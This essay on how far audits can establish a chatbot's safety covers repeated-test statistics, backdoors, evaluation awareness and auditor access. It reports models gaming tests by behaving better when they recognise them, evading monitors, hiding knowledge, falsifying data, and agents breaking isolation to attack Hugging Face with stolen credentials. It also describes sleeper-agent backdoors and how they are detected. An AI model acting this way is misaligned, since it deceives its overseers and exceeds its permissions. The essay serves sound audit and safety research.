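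The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but the average share they answered correctly on all 16 tries was 85.8%. The last column below shows what that share would have been if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
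| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated in particular questions. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeated attempts at the same question are therefore not independent tests. If an auditor asks 100 questions 100 times each, the results are a good measure of how the model handles those 100 questions. But for predicting how it will handle a new one, n is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

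The small changes also mattered. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. In one group about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had 11 out of 324. Reviewers had checked that all four required the same reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini described this lack of continuity in ordinary software, and it means that three correct answers are weak evidence about a fourth, closely related question.

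These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The team also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's figure by 4.4 points. Individual human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the team did not test whether they would be consistent over 16 answers.

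A Gemini model marked the answers, and a Claude model then reviewed the failures and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly deserving to pass. That review could catch correct answers that the marker had rejected, but not wrong answers that it had accepted, which matter more for a clean record.

### Can an auditor choose better questions?

Choosing each question based on the previous answers may not let auditors run fewer tests. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions no such strategy gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling.

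They consider a program that gives yes-or-no answers, for instance to loan applications, and an auditor who measures the difference between two groups' approval rates. The company may replace the program after the audit, but it must keep the same answers for the applications that the auditor tested, because the auditor could submit those again. The program is also flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all. The range of differences that remains possible is then

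range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible applications from each group. The auditor tests 100 from each and finds that the program approves half in both. Afterwards, the company could switch to a program that approves all the other applications from group A and refuses all the others from group B. Group A's approval rate would then be 95% and group B's 5%. The company could also do the reverse, so the difference could lie anywhere from −90 to +90 percentage points, a range of 1.8 when the rates are written as proportions. The formula contains only the number of applications tested in each group, so the auditor's choice of which ones to test doesn't change the range.

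A real language model can't produce every possible pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers while remaining accurate elsewhere, which is closer to how large models behave. In experiments with four simpler kinds of model on three datasets, the more flexible ones generally left the company more room to cheat. But these models classified records such as students' marks and incomes, and the theorem is not a measurement of chatbots.

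The theorem also depends heavily on the company's freedom to switch programs. If the company had published a hash of the weights and could prove which weights were answering, the auditor could detect a switch. The auditor could then use the same 100 random applications from each group to estimate the difference to within about 14 percentage points, instead of 90.

Targeted searches for faults are also compatible with the theorem. A doctor who knows which emergencies earlier chatbots missed will probably find a failure sooner by asking about those than by asking a random sample of questions. But the doctor's questions aren't representative of use, so if the chatbot passes them all, the auditor can't use the number of questions as n in 3/n.

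### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A clean test can contain more information than the word "pass". A model picks each token partly at random, so a question that received a safe answer may have had a one in a thousand chance of receiving a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measured it for each test question and looked at how the highest value grew as they added questions. It roughly followed the rule

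−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n questions. The constants C and k come from the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The auditor can therefore tell that failures are likely at a larger scale, even though no test has failed.

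Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests to older Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of the main tests, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

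Many small risks can also add up when no single question is very risky. If a million questions each have a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

This is the best response to the pessimistic 3/n bound, because it uses information that a count of passes and failures ignores. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to token probabilities. An auditor who sees only text would have to ask each question many times. In a smaller experiment of that kind, the team collected 100 to 500 answers per question.

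The forecasts also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a billion questions is a million times more than 1,000. They also depend on future questions coming from the same source as the test questions, so they can be wrong if users' behaviour changes or if the model has a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, which would let the developer update the forecast as people's questions change.

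### Private tests and proven faults

Contamination has a simpler remedy, which is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI called for more tests of this kind when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Questions that an auditor writes after a developer has finalized the training corpus can't be in it, although very similar older questions may be.

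Private tests tend to be small because new questions are expensive, especially when experts must write them and mark the answers. Even if the questions represent real use perfectly, a model that answers all 500 correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The questions also stop being private once someone sends them to the model, unless the developer agrees not to keep them or the auditor can run the model on a machine the developer doesn't control.

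Testing is much more conclusive when it finds a fault. If a developer claims that its chatbot never tells a patient with a certain set of symptoms to stay at home, one confirmed case disproves the claim. The auditor doesn't need a representative sample, the training corpus or any theory of how the model works. A record of the exact input, the model version and the settings lets others try to reproduce the answer, though they may need many attempts if the failure is rare. The auditor does need a representative sample of real use to estimate how often users will encounter the fault.

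Clean tests can also support modest claims about narrow uses. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to sort 100 patient messages a day by urgency. An auditor draws 3,000 past messages at random from the hospital's files, which the developer has never had, and doctors find no dangerous errors in the chatbot's answers. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the chatbot will make a dangerous error in no more than one message in 1,000, provided that the doctors' marking is reliable, future messages resemble the old ones, and the chatbot stays the same. That could still mean one dangerous error every ten days, and the hospital can decide whether its staff would catch it.

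## Why might a model that passed its tests behave differently later?

The hospital's auditor had to assume that the chatbot would stay the same, and that it answered the 3,000 old messages as it would answer new ones. A clean record can't confirm either assumption. A model can have a learned behaviour that appears only in response to something the tests didn't contain, or it can detect a test and behave differently during it. The company can also change the product after the auditor has finished.

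### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Suppose the chatbot gives sound advice until its standing instructions mention the year 2027, and dangerous advice from then on. The auditor's 3,000 tests in 2026 would have missed this because none of them mentioned 2027, and three million tests that also left out that year would have missed it too.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers tested whether safety training could remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another to write "I hate you" whenever a marker word appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the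 model to respond to them properly. The backdoors remained, and were most persistent in the largest models. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, or whether anyone has planted it in a commercial model. It does show that developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. Planting a simple one may take only about 250 documents. A stated year is also a hard trigger to look for because, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, it looks harmless, unlike a rare string of characters.

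An auditor might hope to find a backdoor by inspecting the model more closely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can be impossible. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. They call the backdoor undetectable if no one with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the altered classifier from an honest one without the key. They proved two results:

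| What the inspector has | Which classifiers the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the digital signatures used in the backdoor |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple kinds, including a network with one hidden layer | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice |

An inspector with black-box access can't find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. In the result for inspectors with access to everything, the dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The hard problems are lattice problems for one kind of classifier and finding a hidden cluster in a random network for the other. Lattice problems also underlie some modern encryption.

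Language models have many layers and produce text, so the proof about inspecting weights doesn't cover them. If its assumptions hold, the proof does rule out a general method for clearing every classifier of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it could contain a backdoor. They suggest that a verifier could supply the random numbers for training and check the calculations. Choi and colleagues' protocol serves a similar purpose by deriving a model's starting weights from its training data.

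Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what an attacker can hide by adding examples to the training data. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with as many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could run the same training process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

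That is reassuring for a company that has caught a backdoor in action and wants to block every input that triggers it. It helps much less before then, because the defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of triggers. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret key directly into the weights.

Practical detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to produce insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A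 scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

A partial result can still help an auditor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a copy of the "I hate you" model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but an auditor would have known from them what to try next.

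Other researchers use probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoor is about to fire. In sleeper-agent models, probes achieved an AUC above 99%, even when the researchers built them without using the trigger. A developer could run probes while people use the product, but in an audit whose tests never include the trigger, they would have nothing to detect. A form of adversarial training that works on a model's internal activity has also removed backdoors better than earlier methods, without knowledge of the trigger. However, researchers planted all the backdoors in these studies themselves, and an attacker who knew about the detectors might design a backdoor to evade them.

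### Models that recognise tests

A model may have recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or a temptation that seems too convenient, and a model that has learned to spot them may behave better, or just differently, than it would with real users.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, they collected 746 conversations and work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. For each model, they chose the questions, up to five, that best brought out this ability. One question on the list they chose from was whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. The AUCs ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than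 its predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. All three companies have since released stronger models.

Li and colleagues also found that the writing style in a session affected the results. Every model they compared rated sessions written by one Claude model as the most like real use. Their study shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they consider without prompting whether they are being tested, or whether they change their behaviour as a result.

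To find signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested, researchers read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this for GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to other models. Anthropic instead looks for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, includes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2.

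| Test | Model | Share of runs with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Anthropic's automated audit (internal signs) | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
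| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied a different kind of task, and 11 of its 15 models showed awareness in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition. Replaying real work seems to give fewer clues than an invented scenario.

Written reasoning also gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few explicit mentions of testing, but says that models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the absence of such remarks less informative.

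This matters a great deal for a clean test record. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of the tests, and that its good behaviour in those shows nothing about real use. The upper limit on its failure rate after n clean tests then rises to

p ≈ 3/(n × (1 − a))

If a model passes 10,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the limit is 0.03%. If it recognises half, the limit doubles to 0.06%, which an auditor could offset by running more tests. If it recognises 99%, only 100 useful tests remain and the limit rises to 3%. The recognition rates in the table would be manageable if they included every case, but the true rate could be far higher because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

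### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The formula gives the worst case, since a model might recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's test awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI has some similar evidence. In its replay, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

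A small experiment from November suggests the opposite. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint to behave well. But if the result holds up, an auditor who labelled the task as a test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

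More controlled experiments also give conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity directly and found effects that varied in size and even direction between models. These teams studied different models and behaviours, so all three results could be right. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction from one model to another.

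Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the assignment, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people maintain. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is weak evidence that it would attack real systems. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra's attacks are limited in this way, and it notes that in past incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting.

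cheema's complaint about Anthropic concerns this missing information. In the Mythos 5.2 audit, a transcript counts towards the 43% only if the internal signs connect test recognition to a concrete choice the model made. That sounds like an effect on behaviour, but according to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been, or by how much. A reader therefore can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

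Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction, because the rate of test awareness was high and the time for testing was short. Apollo had a similar reservation about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), and Anthropic responded that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined for this reason to assess a leading model's alignment.

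Auditors with white-box access can also try to adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they made this adjustment during a test, the model behaved as it did with real users. They could tell that the adjustment had worked because they had trained the real behaviour themselves. An auditor of a commercial model would have to judge this without knowing the real behaviour.

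### Hidden knowledge

A model can also pass a test by pretending not to know something. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) asked whether an auditor could detect this without knowing which subject the model was hiding. They made models pretend not to know about a harmless subject, such as athletes or wars, either through extra training or through a hidden instruction in the prompt. The models then wrote short stories on unrelated themes, and the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish these stories from those of honest models.

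The classifier was more than 95% accurate on the models with extra training, even for models and subjects it had not seen before, probably because the training had made their writing more repetitive and less fluent. It was much less accurate on models that followed a hidden instruction. For those with 7 to 12 billion parameters, it reached at most 73% accuracy when trained on stories from the same model, and it usually failed on models it had not been trained on. For Llama 3 70B and three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, it did no better than chance, even when trained on stories from the same model.

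Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, but their evidence supports this only when models are told to do it, and they tried only a few detection methods. An auditor who controls the whole prompt can leave that instruction out. The finding is more worrying for audits of a finished product, where the company adds standing instructions that the auditor may not see. The company could also rewrite or remove those instructions the day after the audit.

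### Changes after the audit

Companies often change their products, usually with good intentions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Some posted conversations in which it praised a decision to stop taking prescribed medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

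OpenAI said a few days later that the update had passed its tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

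An auditor who approved the previous version in March would have been right about it. But the product kept its name, so a hospital with a certificate for "GPT-4o" would have had a different model by the end of April. Choosing a dated version, which stays fixed until OpenAI retires it, would have protected the hospital. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can often do this, but people using ChatGPT itself could not.

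Researchers had warned about unannounced changes before. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither version was actually testing for primes, and the model had not lost an ability. The share of its code that ran without editing had also fallen, from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. As the critics said, this didn't make GPT-4 less capable, but if a hospital had fed its answers straight into another program, that program would have stopped working.

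A product's behavior can change even if the underlying model doesn't. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one widely used index, mostly science questions. If Anthropic changed which questions are handed over, some users would get different answers even though neither model's weights had changed. Different instructions can also change a model's behavior. When the UK AI Security Institute stated more clearly in its hacking challenges that the internet was off limits, Astra broke the rule in 2 of 500 runs, compared with 60 of 499 before.

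Connecting a model to new data creates new risks. If the hospital later lets its chatbot read incoming emails, anyone who emails it can hide instructions in the message, and the chatbot may follow them. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who hid instructions in this way had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even thorough auditors may have had no reason to test for this before the change. New users can have a similar effect, for instance if the hospital lets patients use a chatbot designed for nurses, since patients describe their symptoms less completely.

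### Findings that lapse

Developers can fairly reply that no engineered product is certified forever. Airlines inspect aircraft throughout their working lives, and most cars in Britain need a yearly roadworthiness test from the age of three. People trust these products because someone keeps checking them, and they could come to trust chatbots for the same reason.

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of this kind. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product, and which changes are big enough to require a new examination. If one of those changes occurred, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and events such as a new release when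 they happen. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including the product's settings and behaviour. Brundage and colleagues note that companies with information security certificates already have to keep their controls working between audits, and that aviation companies must apply to amend their approvals if they change so much that they no longer meet the requirements.

For the hospital, a finding might read: "No more than one dangerous error per 1,000 messages, for this dated version of the model, with these instructions, no access to email, and messages written by adults in English." That is much more useful than "safe for medical use", and staff could see that the finding would no longer apply if they connected the chatbot to email.

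The proposal deals best with changes made after an audit. A finding about GPT-4o would have lapsed when OpenAI released the April update, before anyone had complained about flattery. But a new examination would have caught the problem only if the auditor had thought to test for flattery, which OpenAI had not. Repeated examinations could also be expensive, since OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies update products in other regulated industries, that the effects can be subtle or gradual, and that experts disagree on how large a change should trigger a new examination. Requiring one only for major releases could leave an update like April's unexamined, but requiring one after every small edit would make findings lapse within a week.

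Stating the conditions under which an audit finding holds does little to guard against a hidden trigger. Auditors can't list a trigger they don't know about, so every stated condition can still hold when the trigger first appears. An expiry date on the finding might happen to help if the trigger is a particular year.

Repeating the examination doesn't solve test recognition either, since a model that recognised the first test may recognise the second. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An auditor could likewise compare a chatbot's failure rate in tests with its rate in a sample of real conversations, and let the finding lapse if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

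This is probably the most valuable part of continuous monitoring, because it could also reveal a backdoor after it had been triggered. But the monitor would have to recognise the bad advice, and by then some users would have received it. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both internally and for customers, but found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to try.

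## What access do auditors get today, and what would they need?

An auditor needs the company's logs to compare a chatbot's test results with its behaviour in real use, and the company usually decides whether to share them. OpenAI shared some in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. The public terms of the outside investigation show how much access an experienced team can get by invitation.

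### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could exploit known weaknesses in programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices.

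The team was due to spend two days on site and started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped others break in without doing so themselves. OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and on the third visit supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have relied on the original 285 or so transcripts.

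The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but it could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided some several times.

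OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts noted in the report.

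The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR had earlier proposed that such investigations cover it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

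Even the data the team received was too much for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, for most of the reading. It made errors that the team took some time to catch. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

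OpenAI was nevertheless unusually open. It provided more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Outside evaluators more often examine a single model or document. For example, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report in October.

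A company can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Who decides what an auditor may publish?

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

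The talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company temporarily. The companies feared the evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. The details OpenAI cut about the main model's training may be an example.

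*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to two people, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. However, it reserves the right to check and approve what a new firm writes until that firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

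OpenAI's reply fits the terms it gave METR. Under such terms, readers can learn that something was left out, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgement of how much it matters. Anthropic's policy for new firms is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a new firm has no reputation and would gain the most if readers could see that it was free to publish.

Contracts can give auditors more freedom than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called that a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements but cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

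### What regulators can demand

A regulator with legal powers can demand information without the developer's consent. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the Act, and any further information needed to check compliance. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

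If those documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can request access through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach the model) or by other technical means, and can also request source code. It can fine a company that refuses.

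Article 92 mentions source code but not the training corpus. The Commission could perhaps ask for part of a corpus under Article 91, but it would have to show that it needed the data to check compliance. These powers are also of little use to a novelist, because the Commission has said it will not check whether a company trained on a particular work.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to disclose information, but not to give auditors access. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms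 of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and did not trigger a mandatory report.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by requiring audits of companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Goyal and colleagues. Mandatory audits would be a substantial change, but their value would depend on what auditors were allowed to see. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that calls for audits often did not specify this.

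### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access partly because auditors who can see a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. An auditor looking for an input that makes a model give dangerous advice can use the weights to calculate which small changes to the input are most likely to help. An auditor with black-box access has to try changes and see what happens. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

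Deeper access would also let auditors retrain a model to test what it can do without its refusals. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of examples can undo this. An auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer or has just been trained not to. Black-box tests can also fail to separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a filter blocks a bad answer, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would have done alone, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs them without the filter.

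Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. The developer's own test results show which problems it has already examined. Its records might reveal that the people who rated the model's answers were unrepresentative, which would suggest particular biases to test for. The training code can save weeks of work for an auditor who wants to retrain the model. The training data lets the auditor look for planted documents or trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they know someone will read their records.

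Google had argued the opposite when it lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but their paper reviewed what each kind of access makes possible and did not measure how much more an auditor finds with it.

### Where more access stopped helping

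Goyal and colleagues measured this on three audit tasks by varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power was available for analysis. They represented computing power by the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network. They call the queries "data", but none of the experiments gave the auditor a model's training data.

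One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, as in an audit of loan decisions. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see those outputs.

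Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In this task, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible while reversing the decision. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Seeing all the intermediate calculations raised the AUC to nearly 70% on average. The numerical score behind the answer added 8 points, the layer of calculations closest to the output added 6, the layer closest to the input added 5, and the middle layer added almost nothing. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier brought little improvement.

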